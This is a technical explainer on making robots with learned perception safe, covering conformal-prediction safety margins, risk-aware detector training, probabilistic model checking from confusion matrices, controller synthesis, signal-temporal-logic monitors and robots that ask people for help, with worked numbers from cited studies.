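A filter can prevent a robot from finishing its task as well as slow it down. If a learned controller keeps proposing to drive straight at a crate, the filter will keep blocking it, and the robot will stay in front of the crate until someone moves the robot or the crate. Large learned policies add a further problem because they have usually learned from recordings in which the robot did what the controller commanded. When a filter pushes the arm aside to miss a cup, the arm may end up in a position that appears in none of the recordings, and the policy's next proposals can be worse as a result. Counting only collisions would miss both problems, so a fair trial runs the same policy on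 the same tasks with and without the filter, and records the finished tasks and the time they took as well as the collisions.

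## Setting safety margins for learned perception

A safety filter needs a bound on the error in the robot's measured distances. For a learned detector, engineers can estimate this bound from the detector's errors using conformal prediction, which widens a model's outputs until they contain the truth at a rate the designer has chosen.

### From detector errors to a margin

For a detector that draws boxes around obstacles, the method works as follows.

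1. Gather scenes that played no part in training the detector, and measure where every obstacle really is.
2. In each scene, find the smallest distance by which all the boxes must grow on every side to enclose the obstacles completely. This distance is the scene's error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For n scenes and a target of 90%, take the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This is the margin.
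5. On the working robot, enlarge every box by the margin before the planner sees it.

With 99 scenes, (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error.

To see why this works, add the error from one new scene to the 99. If the new scene is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the margin is big enough. If α is the permitted miss rate, the guarantee is

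**P(new error ≤ margin) ≥ 1 − α.**

The argument uses only ranks. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a navigation design for a robot that balances on a ball, points out that it therefore holds for any predictor, but a bad detector gets a wide margin.

The number of scenes limits how high the target can be. With 99 scenes, the highest possible target is 99%, and the margin then equals the largest error observed. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 scenes.

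A margin also helps little when the detector misses an object completely. If the detector draws no box for a grey crate, the nearest other box has to grow by metres to reach it, so that scene's error is among the largest. If nine of the 99 scenes contain such a miss, the 90th smallest error, which sets the margin, is still small, and the margin does not protect against missed crates. If ten do, the margin jumps to several metres and the robot can hardly move.

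The condition that scenes be "of the same kind" is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the calibration scenes and the new scene is equally probable. Calibrating at noon and driving at dusk violates this condition. So does calibrating on 99 frames from one video, because they show nearly the same scene 99 times.

### What the 90% is an average of

A robot checks for obstacles many times on one trip, so a 90% guarantee for each check gives little assurance about the whole trip. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the chance of any miss by adding up the miss rates of all the checks. With a 10% miss rate per check, the bound reaches 100% after ten checks and is useless. The designer can instead divide a total allowed miss rate among the checks, as *Safe-Ballbot* suggests. Spreading 10% over 20 checks leaves 0.5% for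 each, which requires at least 199 calibration scenes and a wider margin.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 scenes that the engineers might have collected. A team that happens to collect too many easy scenes gets a margin that is too small. About one team in a hundred would get a margin that covers 82% of new scenes or fewer.

The most important safety concern is that the 90% target is an average over all scenes. Suppose 90% of a warehouse robot's scenes are open aisles and 10% are a cluttered loading bay. A margin that works in every aisle and never in the loading bay meets the target exactly. If the company then uses the robot only in the loading bay, the margin fails every time. Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately on scenes from the loading bay, but they can only do this for difficult places they have thought of.

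### When the margin changes the route

Suppose engineers record their calibration scenes while the robot drives with the original boxes. Once they enlarge the boxes, the robot swings wider around each crate and sees it from angles that the recordings don't contain. Enlarging the boxes therefore breaks exchangeability between the recorded scenes and the new ones. If the engineers record again, they get a new margin, which changes the route again.

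*Perceive with Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each calibration room by the detector's largest error across a fixed set of positions that the planner may use. The robot can then change its route freely, because the score already allows for the worst position on any route through that room. Only the rooms have to be exchangeable. A single probability also covers the whole trip, which solves the problem of adding up checks.

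Obstacles hidden from a position don't count towards its error. The planner handles those by keeping the robot off ground it hasn't seen. The team also guards against an unlucky set of rooms by requiring 99% confidence that the miss rate stays within the permitted limit. For 400 rooms and a limit of 15%, that means using roughly the 357th smallest error instead of the 341st, which the basic rule would use.

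Planning for the worst position makes the boxes very large at first. To shrink them, the robot keeps a patch of ground marked as occupied only if it has marked that patch as occupied in every observation so far. This is sound as long as the margin is big enough for the room, because the robot then never marks an obstacle as free ground. If the margin is too small, one bad observation can erase part of an obstacle from the map for the rest of the trip.

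### A four-legged robot among chairs

Mei and colleagues tested this on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in rooms 8 metres square with one to five chairs. They used an existing detection network, 3DETR. With a permitted miss rate of 15%, the margin was 75 centimetres. For comparison, the team calibrated on the average over positions instead of the worst position, which gave a margin of 5 centimetres.

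The robot with the 75-centimetre margin had no collisions in 100 new rooms. In one comparison, the robot with the averaged margin collided in 14% of rooms and marked part of an obstacle as free ground in 54%. When the team gave getting closer to the goal ten times as much weight in the planner, the share of rooms with such a miss rose to 64%, but collisions fell to 2%. Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that a small change in the planner can make an averaged margin unsafe. The increase in misses supports that interpretation, but the drop in collisions shows that a higher miss rate doesn't always mean more collisions.

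The team tested the real robot with a 73-centimetre margin from simulation, walking it through 30 arrangements of chairs at an average of 0.4 metres per second. It collided in three of them, compared with half when it used the averaged margin. The team then raised the speed to 1.5 metres per second in 15 more rooms. With the 73-centimetre margin, the robot collided in 20% of these rooms and reached the goal in 53%. With the averaged margin, it collided in 67% and reached the goal in 33%.

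The 20% collision rate is above the permitted 15%, but it comes from only three collisions. A robot with a true rate of 15% would have three or more in 15 runs about 40% of the time. The result is also compatible with a true rate close to 50%, so the fast runs neither confirm nor refute the guarantee. A stronger reason to doubt it is that the simulated rooms had one to five chairs and the real ones had four to eight. The two sets were therefore not exchangeable, and extra chairs give the detector more chances to make a large error. The trials do support the claim that allowing for the worst position prevented many collisions that the averaged margin did not.

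### People who react, and places that change

People, unlike chairs, react to a robot, so changing how it drives also changes the behaviour it has to predict. A pedestrian may step back from a cautious robot and walk in front of a bold one. In simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of several drones, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) found that a margin calibrated once lost its coverage as the driving policy changed. A margin that started very wide, and narrowed only as far as the expected change in behaviour allowed, kept its coverage at the 90% target.

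Engineers can at least detect such a shift by counting misses. If a robot with a target miss rate of 10% misses 20% of the time in use, its surroundings no longer match the calibration data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) measures the shift by the difference between these two rates.

The robot can also adjust the margin as it operates. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a home robot that must keep further from a person than from a sofa. The robot's vision model often gives an object several plausible labels, so the software keeps them all and uses the largest clearance among them. A larger model supplies the correct label a little later. If that label was not among those kept, the software counts a miss and lowers the permitted miss rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes it more cautious. After each success it raises the rate by 0.5 points. Nine successes therefore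 offset one miss, and over a long run the actual miss rate settles near 10%.

This long-run result doesn't need exchangeability. But the margin grows only after a miss, and the first miss in a new room may hurt somebody. The method also depends on the larger model being right. On a real four-legged robot, the plausible labels included the correct one 90.7% of the time, almost exactly the target rate, but the robot still came too close to something in 5 of 30 trials.

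### How wide a margin is worth having

A robot of width r that keeps a margin of q on each side can pass through a gap only if the gap is at least 2q + r wide. For a 40-centimetre-wide robot to pass through a 90-centimetre doorway, the margin can be at most 25 centimetres. With the 75-centimetre margin, the robot would need an opening at least 1.9 metres wide.

The coverage level, 1 − α, is therefore a design variable, like the choice of sensor or the top speed. Baras and colleagues treat it this way in their TRADES-X tool, which trades off coverage against how cautiously the robot drives. They show example routes with and without enlarged boxes, but they give no measurements at different coverage levels, which a designer needs to choose a level.

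Mei and colleagues come closer to such a curve, though they designed their test for another purpose. They used some of their 400 rooms to train the detector further and the rest to calibrate it.

| Rooms for extra training | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75 m | 90% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

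No version collided, so the extra 29 centimetres between the last two rows reduced the share of goals reached by 18 percentage points without measurably improving safety. The last margin is so wide partly because the team had data from only 100 rooms. To be 99% confident with so little data, the team has to use roughly the 94th smallest error out of 100.

The margin also depends on the shape of the detector's output. When the team turned the chairs at random angles, the boxes fitted badly because they always line up with the walls, and the margin grew to 1.10 metres. A network that predicts which patches of floor are occupied follows a chair's outline more closely. Mei and colleagues report the resulting gain in goals reached as 46% in one part of their paper and 40% in another, again without collisions.

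In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) varied the coverage level from 30% to 90% in simulated fields with five round obstacles. Their margin covers errors in the model of the robot's motion, not errors in perception, but it has the same effect on the planner. As the level increased, the share of a small drone's planned routes that succeeded rose from about 80% to 100%, compared with about 55% when the planner treated its model as exact. The planner also found routes for fewer problems at higher levels, though they describe the decrease as moderate.

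A designer who wanted 80% of routes to succeed would thus have needed a setting of only 30%. Measuring the curve is worthwhile because the guarantee is a lower bound, and the real success rate can be far higher. The guarantee can also be weaker than it looks, because, as Natraj and colleagues note, their probability is an average over planning problems, including those for which the planner finds no route. If the planner solves only half of the problems, all the failures permitted by a 90% level could fall in that half, and 20% of the routes driven could fail, though this didn't happen in their tests.

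The home-robot study by Wang and colleagues reports enough data to weigh completed searches against clearance violations. It simulated 2,195 searches for household objects, ending a run as soon as the robot came closer to any object than that object's label allowed. Suppose a completed search has a value of b, a clearance violation has a loss of c, and a run that ends in neither has a value of zero. The last column gives the largest c at which the robot is still worth running.

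| Margin | Searches completed | Violations | Largest worthwhile c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what objects are | 11.3% | 25.5% | 0.44b |
| Follows the most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% | 1.40b |
| CoSMO, perfect labels for calibration | 13.8% | 9.8% | 1.41b |
| CoSMO, labels from another detector | 16.5% | 10.5% | 1.57b |
| Widest clearance around everything | 8.7% | 8.9% | 0.98b |

The widest clearance causes the fewest violations, but the robot completes so few searches that this version stops being worthwhile at a lower c than any of the three above it. If c is below about 0.73b, using the most likely label is best. Between 0.73b and 1.57b, CoSMO with labels from another detector is best. Wang and colleagues describe that version as slightly less safe than the one with perfect labels, but it also completed more searches. Above 1.57b, the robot should stay on its charger.

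These trade-offs apply to cramped houses, where wide margins often block doorways and corridors. In a more open layout, CoSMO cut violations by 40% compared with following the most likely label, and completed searches fell by only half a percentage point. The same coverage level can therefore prevent many more searches from being completed in a flat than in a warehouse.

Designers are tempted to trim a safety margin wherever it blocks the robot's path. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) clips the regions around pedestrians for this reason, but warns that the guarantee no longer holds after clipping, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

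Measured margins can be narrower than the ones they replace. A common safety standard for industrial robots assumes that people may approach at a fixed high speed, which leads to large protected zones. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrates a camera system's predictions of where a person's joints will be. Its zones had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the standard's model, and the person was outside the predicted zone about once in 6,000 predictions. Margins computed from a normal distribution did not meet the study's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

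### Training the detector on the errors that matter

A better detector can use a narrower safety margin. But ordinary training counts all errors of the same size equally, even though some are harmless and others cause a crash. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues trained networks to avoid the errors that cause crashes.

Their main example is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, using a camera to judge its angle. Suppose it leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network reports 0.4, the motor pushes back too hard, but in the right direction. If it reports 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2, so ordinary training treats them alike. The team added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

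**loss = usual error + λ × ρ(state, error).**

ρ is the future cost of making that error in that state when the controller acts on the error, and λ is the weight on this cost. The team computed ρ by working backwards through a model of the pendulum. A risk setting moves ρ from the average future cost at 0 towards the worst case at 1, using CVaR in between.

On noisy images, the usual training kept the pendulum up for an average of 234 out of a possible 500 time steps. The new loss raised this to 492 with pessimism set to 0, which is the plain average. Settings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gave between 473 and 489, and 0.99 gave only 391. The gain therefore came from judging errors by their consequences, and pessimism added nothing. Corso and colleagues suggest that extreme pessimism hurts because, if the worst case always ends in a fall, an accurate estimate no longer lowers the predicted cost, so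 training no longer rewards accuracy.

The same function can show engineers which training examples to collect. They look for states where the worst possible error would lead to a much worse outcome than no error. States where the pendulum is certain to fall don't qualify, because accurate perception can't prevent the fall. With only 50 training examples, choosing them this way raised the average from 152 steps to 500 at the best of five risk settings. The other four settings averaged between 273 and 438 steps, and results varied widely between repetitions.

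Corso and colleagues also trained a camera system that warns an aircraft of others nearby. They simulated 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near-collision without evasive action. Using both techniques cut near-collisions by 37% compared with ordinary training, and most of that reduction came from choosing the training images. Yet the two detectors scored almost the same on the usual measures. Both found just under 40% of the aircraft in a set of test images, and nearly 80% of their detections were correct.

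In the aircraft test, ρ counts only missed aircraft. It omits false alarms because they reduce efficiency, not safety, but a delivery robot that brakes for shadows loses some of its benefit. The method also needs a model of the controller, so a new controller requires a new ρ and more training. Corso and colleagues stress that the method gives no guarantee.

The extra training in Mei and colleagues' table applies a simpler version of the idea and then adds a guarantee. The usual score for a box is its overlap with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. If a crate covers 1 square metre, a box of 0.8 square metres inside it scores 0.8, and so does a box of 1.25 square metres around it. The smaller box leaves a fifth of the crate uncovered, where the robot could hit it, while the larger one only makes the robot's detour slightly longer. The team's loss gives the most weight to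 the part of the obstacle left outside the box. With 200 rooms for this training and 200 new ones for calibration, the margin fell from 75 to 64 centimetres. The calibration rooms must be new because a detector makes smaller errors on scenes it was trained on, and a margin based on those errors would be too narrow.

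## Computing a robot's failure rate from its perception errors

Engineers need p, the chance that the whole robot fails, to apply the break-even rule. Testing a detector on labelled pictures gives them only the share of pictures it gets wrong. A robot that misreads one picture in three may still drive safely if the next picture corrects the mistake, while one that misreads a picture in a thousand may crash the first time it does so. A calibrated margin doesn't give p either, because it only bounds the size of an error.

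Engineers can use probabilistic model checking to calculate p from the detector's measured errors and models of the controller and the robot's motion. An engineer lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to every other. A program such as PRISM or Storm then computes the chance of reaching any state the engineer has marked as a failure. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the method to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to verify programs that make random choices. They report that mobile robots in offices and care homes now run it in their control software to plan tasks as their maps change.

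### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

A camera and a neural network have far too many possible inputs to list as states. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a study of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera picture how far the plane is from the line and which way it is pointing. In their model, they replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network mistakes each true state for another.

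The team divided the plane's position into five bands and its heading into roughly straight, left and right. It then ran the network on 11,108 pictures whose true position and heading were known. The counts for heading were as follows.

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
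| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives a probability. The network has a 2,139/7,035 = 30.4% chance of classifying a plane that points straight ahead as pointing left. The error with a count of zero gets a probability of zero in the model, although 2,101 pictures are too few to rule out an error that happens once in several thousand. The team made a second table for position and, to keep the model small, treated the two kinds of error as independent.

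The rest of the model is ordinary logic. For example, if the network estimates that the plane is on the line and pointing left, the controller steers right. Each turn changes the plane's heading by one band and usually moves it one band sideways. The plane fails if it gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The full model has 15 combinations of position and heading and is a Markov chain, which means the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.

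### Three moves along a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues show their computed probabilities as graphs, but a reader can work through a few moves of their published model by hand. The plane starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. Adding up the probabilities of the readings that lead to each command gives the controller a 61% chance of going straight, a 12% chance of turning left and a 27% chance of turning right. A plane that has wrongly turned right is to the right of the line and pointing right. From there it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of both mistakes is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. A model checker does the same multiplication for every possible path and adds up the results.

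| Failure within three moves | Without run-time check | With run-time check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the line | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turned more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The network gets the heading wrong on 30% of pictures, yet the plane fails on fewer than 3% of these short trips, because a correction follows most wrong turns. The calculation also shows that about 99% of the departures from the taxiway are on the right-hand side, because the network often classifies a plane pointing straight ahead as pointing left, and sometimes does the same with a plane pointing right. Adding training pictures of planes pointing right would therefore help more than trying to raise accuracy in general.

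The run-time check in the last column looks at values inside the network. The team used a separate set of 5,554 pictures to extract rules that describe the internal values typical of wrong estimates. If a new picture matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it goes to a safe state. The rules rejected 18% of the 11,108 pictures. On the rest, heading accuracy rose only from 70% to 76%, but both kinds of failure fell by more than half. The check was especially good at removing one of the most dangerous errors, mistaking a plane that points right for one that points left. The chance of this error fell from 10.7% to 4.8%.

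If the rejections are independent, the system rejects ten pictures in a row at any one position about 3 times in 100 million. But a smeared lens could make it reject all ten, and the plane would then stop far more often than the model predicts. The failure probabilities above also assume independence.

### When errors come together

Suppose a detector misses a crate in 2% of frames, and the robot hits the crate only if the detector misses it in three particular frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of a crash is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If the detector always misses the crate in either all three frames or none, because the crate is the same grey as the mud around it, the chance is 2%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but the failure rates differ by a factor of 2,500.

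Real detectors lie in between. If the chance of missing the crate again after a miss is r, the chance of three misses is 0.02r². With r at 50%, this is 1 in 200, which is 625 times the figure for independent misses.

Clustered errors can also make a robot safer than it would be if its errors were independent. Suppose the miss rate is 2% per frame, a trip has 100 frames, and one miss is enough to cause a crash. With independent misses, 87% of trips end in a crash, but if all the misses fall on the same 2% of trips, only 2% do. The designer therefore can't treat the independent calculation as a best case or a worst case without knowing how many errors it takes to cause a failure.

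Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are independent and that conditions don't change, and they describe relaxing this assumption as a challenge for future research. One fix is to add the previous reading to the model's state, with one error table for frames that follow a correct reading and another for frames that follow a wrong one. The larger model should still be quick to analyse, since PRISM analysed 30 steps of the taxiing model in under a tenth of a second. But engineers would have to measure errors on continuous recordings, because a shuffled collection of pictures doesn't show which errors follow one another.

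### Separate tables for light and dark

Darkness is an obvious reason for errors to cluster, since it lasts for the whole trip. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the Boeing pictures into bright and dark and made a table for each group. TaxiNet got the heading right on 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. They then computed the chance of failure over 40 steps for a plane that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

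| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright for 40 steps | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20, then dark for 20 | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20, then bright for 20 | 36.8% |
| Dark for 40 steps | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The single table's failure rate of 31% is close to the average. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the pictures are dark, and if the same share of trips took place in the dark, about 33% of all trips would fail. But 31% is ten times the true rate on a bright day and little more than half the true rate in the dark. Under the break-even rule for jobs that nobody would otherwise do, the acceptable loss from a failure is up to 2.3 times the value of the task if calculated from the single table. With separate tables, the limit is 32 times in the light and 0.8 times in the dark. An operator who puts the loss at five times the value of the task would scrap the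 system based on the single table, but would run it in good light only based on the separate ones.

The same method can compare routes as well as lighting conditions. For a simulated model race car that uses a laser scanner, Watson and colleagues made a table for each type of track segment. The worst-case chance of failure was 34% over four left turns, 7% over four right turns and zero over four straights. They suggest the car might be fit for a clockwise track while it still needs work for an anticlockwise one.

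A designer often can't say in what order the conditions will come. For this case the team looked for a set of starting conditions from which any segment, bright or dark, fails with probability at most ε, and after which the surviving planes still meet the same conditions. The chance of failure over k segments is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For the plane in unpredictable light, ε is 0.306, so the bound for five segments is 84%. This bound is valid but too loose to support a decision. If all the segments are bright, ε can be 0.01 and the bound is 4.9%.

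Separate tables account only for anticipated causes of clustered errors. Within the dark table, the model still draws each reading independently, so it treats ten consecutive errors caused by one shadow as unrelated. The motion model is also crude, and Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat the computed probabilities with caution. The comparison between light and dark is more trustworthy than either probability, because both come from the same crude model.

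### Ranges in place of single rates

Even without clustering, the probabilities in a confusion matrix are only estimates. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced each probability with a range in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when it detects an obstacle ahead. They build the ranges in three steps.

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
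2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate from the number of pictures in which the detector saw the obstacle.
3. Widen the interval at both ends by the amount that the detection rate changes across the bin, estimated from a smooth curve fitted to all the data.

The third step is needed because the detection rate varies within a bin. In one of the team's tests, an artificial detector had a 62% chance of seeing the obstacle at 30 metres and a 38% chance at 40 metres. A single rate of 50% for that bin would be too optimistic for a car at the far edge. Widening that rate by the difference, about 24 points in each direction, gives a range of roughly 26% to 74% before adding the statistical uncertainty. With bins 2 metres wide, the rate around 35 metres changes by only 5 points across a bin, but each bin contains fewer pictures, so its confidence interval is wider.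 The model checker finds the lowest and highest chance of a collision that the ranges allow.

The team tried this with YOLO11, a widely used detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. They built the model from 181,000 pictures collected on 500 slow approaches. They then ran 500 braking tests from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 (66%). The range computed from the model contained the measured crash rate at every bin width the team tried. The results of an earlier method, which uses a single estimated rate for each bin, never contained it. Without the third step, the ranges contained the measured rate only when the bins were narrow.

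A range that contains the true rate is not necessarily useful, since a range from 0 to 100% always contains it. In the test with the artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues found that their ranges were quite conservative when the bins were wide. A designer could use such a range to reject this car, which crashes in most tests, but might find it too wide to approve a good one.

The ranges don't solve the problem of clustering either. If the 2% miss rate for the grey crate became a range of 1% to 4%, the highest chance of three independent misses would be 64 in a million, still far below 2 in 100. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the 181,000 pictures came in runs of about 360, each from a single approach, and so contain less information than the same number of independent pictures would.

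### Letting the calculation choose the controller

So far the controller has been fixed. But a program that can compute one controller's failure rate in a fraction of a second can also try thousands of controllers and keep the best. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this, DeepDECS, which returns a Pareto front of designs.

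In the main DeepDECS example, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. Collisions are not catastrophic, but the robot must complete at least 90% of its journeys without one. DeepDECS uses a run-time check, which here passes when the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%. The method makes one confusion matrix for predictions that pass and another for those that fail, so the controller can treat them differently.

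Predictions that pass the check are much more reliable than those that fail it. The model assumes that the other machine, when present, is on a collision course 25% of the time. Combined with the published error counts, this implies that a prediction of "clear" is wrong 1.8% of the time if it passed the check and 9.6% if it failed. A prediction of a collision is correct 82% of the time if it passed and 46% if it failed.

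The published probabilities and times are enough to calculate by hand how some of the possible designs perform. The other machine is present 80% of the time, a journey takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 seconds and each collision adds 2.57 seconds. The last column gives the extra time divided by the reduction in collisions, both relative to the row above.

| When the robot waits | Collisions | Average time | Seconds per collision avoided |
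|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 10.5 s | – |
| Predicted collision, check passed | 13.1% | 10.8 s | 5 |
| Any predicted collision | 2.8% | 12.3 s | 14 |
| Anything except a "clear" that passed | 1.2% | 14.0 s | 105 |
| Whenever the other machine is present | 0% | 30.0 s | 1,380 |

The first two designs don't meet the 90% requirement. To choose among the others, the designer has to decide how much of the robot's time is worth spending to avoid one collision. The third design is best if the answer is one minute, and the fourth is best if it is ten. The last design is best only if the answer is more than about 23 minutes.

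The check is most useful when the designer wants a very safe robot. Without it, the controller couldn't distinguish a reliable "clear" from an unreliable one. To reduce collisions to 1.2%, it would have to wait at random after most "clear" predictions, and the average journey would take 22.6 seconds instead of 14.0. At the 10% collision rate the requirement permits, the check saves only about a quarter of a second.

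Calinescu and colleagues searched a wider range of designs with PRISM, including ones that wait with a set probability, and tried a second check that tests whether small changes to the input would alter the prediction. A robot with perfect perception gave the best front, a robot with both checks came closest to it, and a robot with no checks gave the worst. When they designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right, the predicted results generally differed from the actual ones, and only two designs on the predicted front met the 90% requirement.

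Adding a check provably cannot make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. In practice, the amount of test data limits the number of checks, because n checks divide the data among 2ⁿ tables. Five checks produce 32 tables, some of which may contain too few examples to give reliable rates.

The waiting times in the table also assume that the situation after each wait is independent of the situation before it. This applies both to whether the other machine is present and on a collision course and to whether the network perceives the situation correctly. But a machine that has broken down in the robot's path will still be there five seconds later, and the network may well make the same error again. In such cases, the model underestimates either the delay or the number of collisions.

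The error tables also go out of date when conditions change. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to robots already in operation by updating the network, measuring its errors again and computing a new controller from the results. But operators need labelled examples from the new conditions to measure the new errors, and until they have them, the robot uses a controller computed from the old table.

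## When the robot should stop or ask a person for help

A designer can use a failure rate computed in advance to estimate how many failures to expect in a year, but not to predict when each one will happen. Warning of a particular failure requires a run-time monitor, which is software that checks the robot's behavior as it works and raises an alarm when the robot breaks a requirement or is about to. Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, such as "cross the yard and stay away from the fuel store", and somebody has to turn them into arithmetic before a program can check them.

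### From a sentence to a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for doing this. It joins measurable conditions with words about time, chiefly "always" and "eventually". The rule "reach the goal within a minute and never enter this zone" becomes

eventually (in the goal) AND always (outside the zone),

with both parts covering the same 60 seconds.

An STL rule also has a robustness score, which measures how comfortably the robot met the rule or how badly it broke it. Suppose the goal is a circle of radius 1 metre and the zone a circle of radius 2 metres. At each moment, "in the goal" scores 1 minus the distance to the goal's centre, and "outside the zone" scores the distance to the zone's centre minus 2. "Eventually" takes the highest score of the run, because one good moment is enough. "Always" takes the lowest, because one bad moment breaks the rule. "And" takes the lower of the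 two results:

**ρ = min( max over time of [1 − d_goal], min over time of [d_zone − 2] ).**

Here is an invented run:

| Time | Distance to goal centre | "In the goal" | Distance to zone centre | "Outside the zone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | −9 | 6 m | 4 |
| 20 s | 6 m | −5 | 2.3 m | 0.3 |
| 40 s | 3 m | −2 | 4.5 m | 2.5 |
| 60 s | 0.4 m | 0.6 | 7 m | 5 |

The best goal score is 0.6 and the worst zone score is 0.3, so ρ is 0.3. The robot met the rule with 30 centimetres to spare. If it had cut the corner and passed 1.9 metres from the zone's centre, ρ would be −0.1.

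The score reflects only the worst moment. A robot that enters the zone by 10 centimetres for an instant scores the same as one that drives 10 centimetres inside the edge for half a minute. If a rule combines a distance with a speed limit, the minimum compares metres with metres per second, so the designer has to scale them, and the scaling affects which requirement determines the score.

While the robot is driving, the monitor can report a zone entry immediately, but it can't report a failure to reach the goal until the minute is up. An alarm that triggers at zero comes too late to prevent the entry, so the threshold has to allow for the robot's stopping distance.

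### Three robots, one violation

The Maryland group's verification tool, VERITAS, requires a design to pass checks by proofs, simulation statistics and STL monitors. It produces the proofs by translating the SysML diagrams into timed automata, which are lists of states with clocks attached, and using a model checker to search them for any sequence of events that breaks a requirement. It estimates the failure rate from repeated PERFECT simulations. The STL monitors then check the robot while it operates.

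Baras and colleagues demonstrate part of this on a team of three robots. They divided the fleet's requirements into one mission per robot and wrote each mission as a reach-and-avoid rule in STL. An optimiser planned routes that satisfied the rules under a linearised model of the robots' motion. VERITAS then scored the trajectories the robots actually followed. Robots 1 and 3 passed, scoring 0.199 and 0.999, while robot 2 slightly violated its rule, scoring −0.04. Since the optimiser accepts only routes that satisfy the rules in its own model, the violation probably came from a difference between that model and the robot's actual motion.

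Baras and colleagues write that the positive scores "certify" the two robots, which is too strong. One successful trajectory doesn't show how often a robot will meet its rule. The robots were also scored after the drive, so robot 2's violation was detected too late to prevent it. On real robots, margins this small may be within measurement error. If the scores are in metres, robot 2 violated its rule by only 4 centimetres, far less than the average camera-tracking error in the Boxi recordings.

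Each method has limits. A proof covers a simplified model, which may leave out wheel slip or a detector that misses grey crates. Simulation can show that a fault didn't appear in the runs so far, but not that it is absent. A monitor can't improve the design and, like a safety filter, can't react to an obstacle that the detector missed. All three take their rules from the same requirements model. Baras and colleagues count this as a strength, because all the evidence traces back to one source. But if somebody draws the forbidden zone a metre too small in that model, an unsafe design can pass every check.

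### Which bowl?

Many requests can't be expressed as distances. If somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot can't use a zone or deadline to determine which one they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that lets robots recognise such cases.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the request, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
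2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The software discards every option below a threshold, which the team sets by conformal prediction from 400 scenarios with known right answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the robot would ask a question if the probabilities were 0.50 for the plastic bowl and 0.38 for the metal one, but not if they were 0.85 and 0.08.

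The person can pick the right action only if the robot keeps it as an option, so the calibrated rate at which the right action is kept is also a guaranteed success rate, provided that people answer correctly. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability that the right action received at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a real arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so somebody had to be available almost every time. Help raised the success rate by 36 percentage points, so by the break-even rule it was worthwhile only if the interruptions in a helped trial were less than 39% (0.36/0.92) as bad as a failure.

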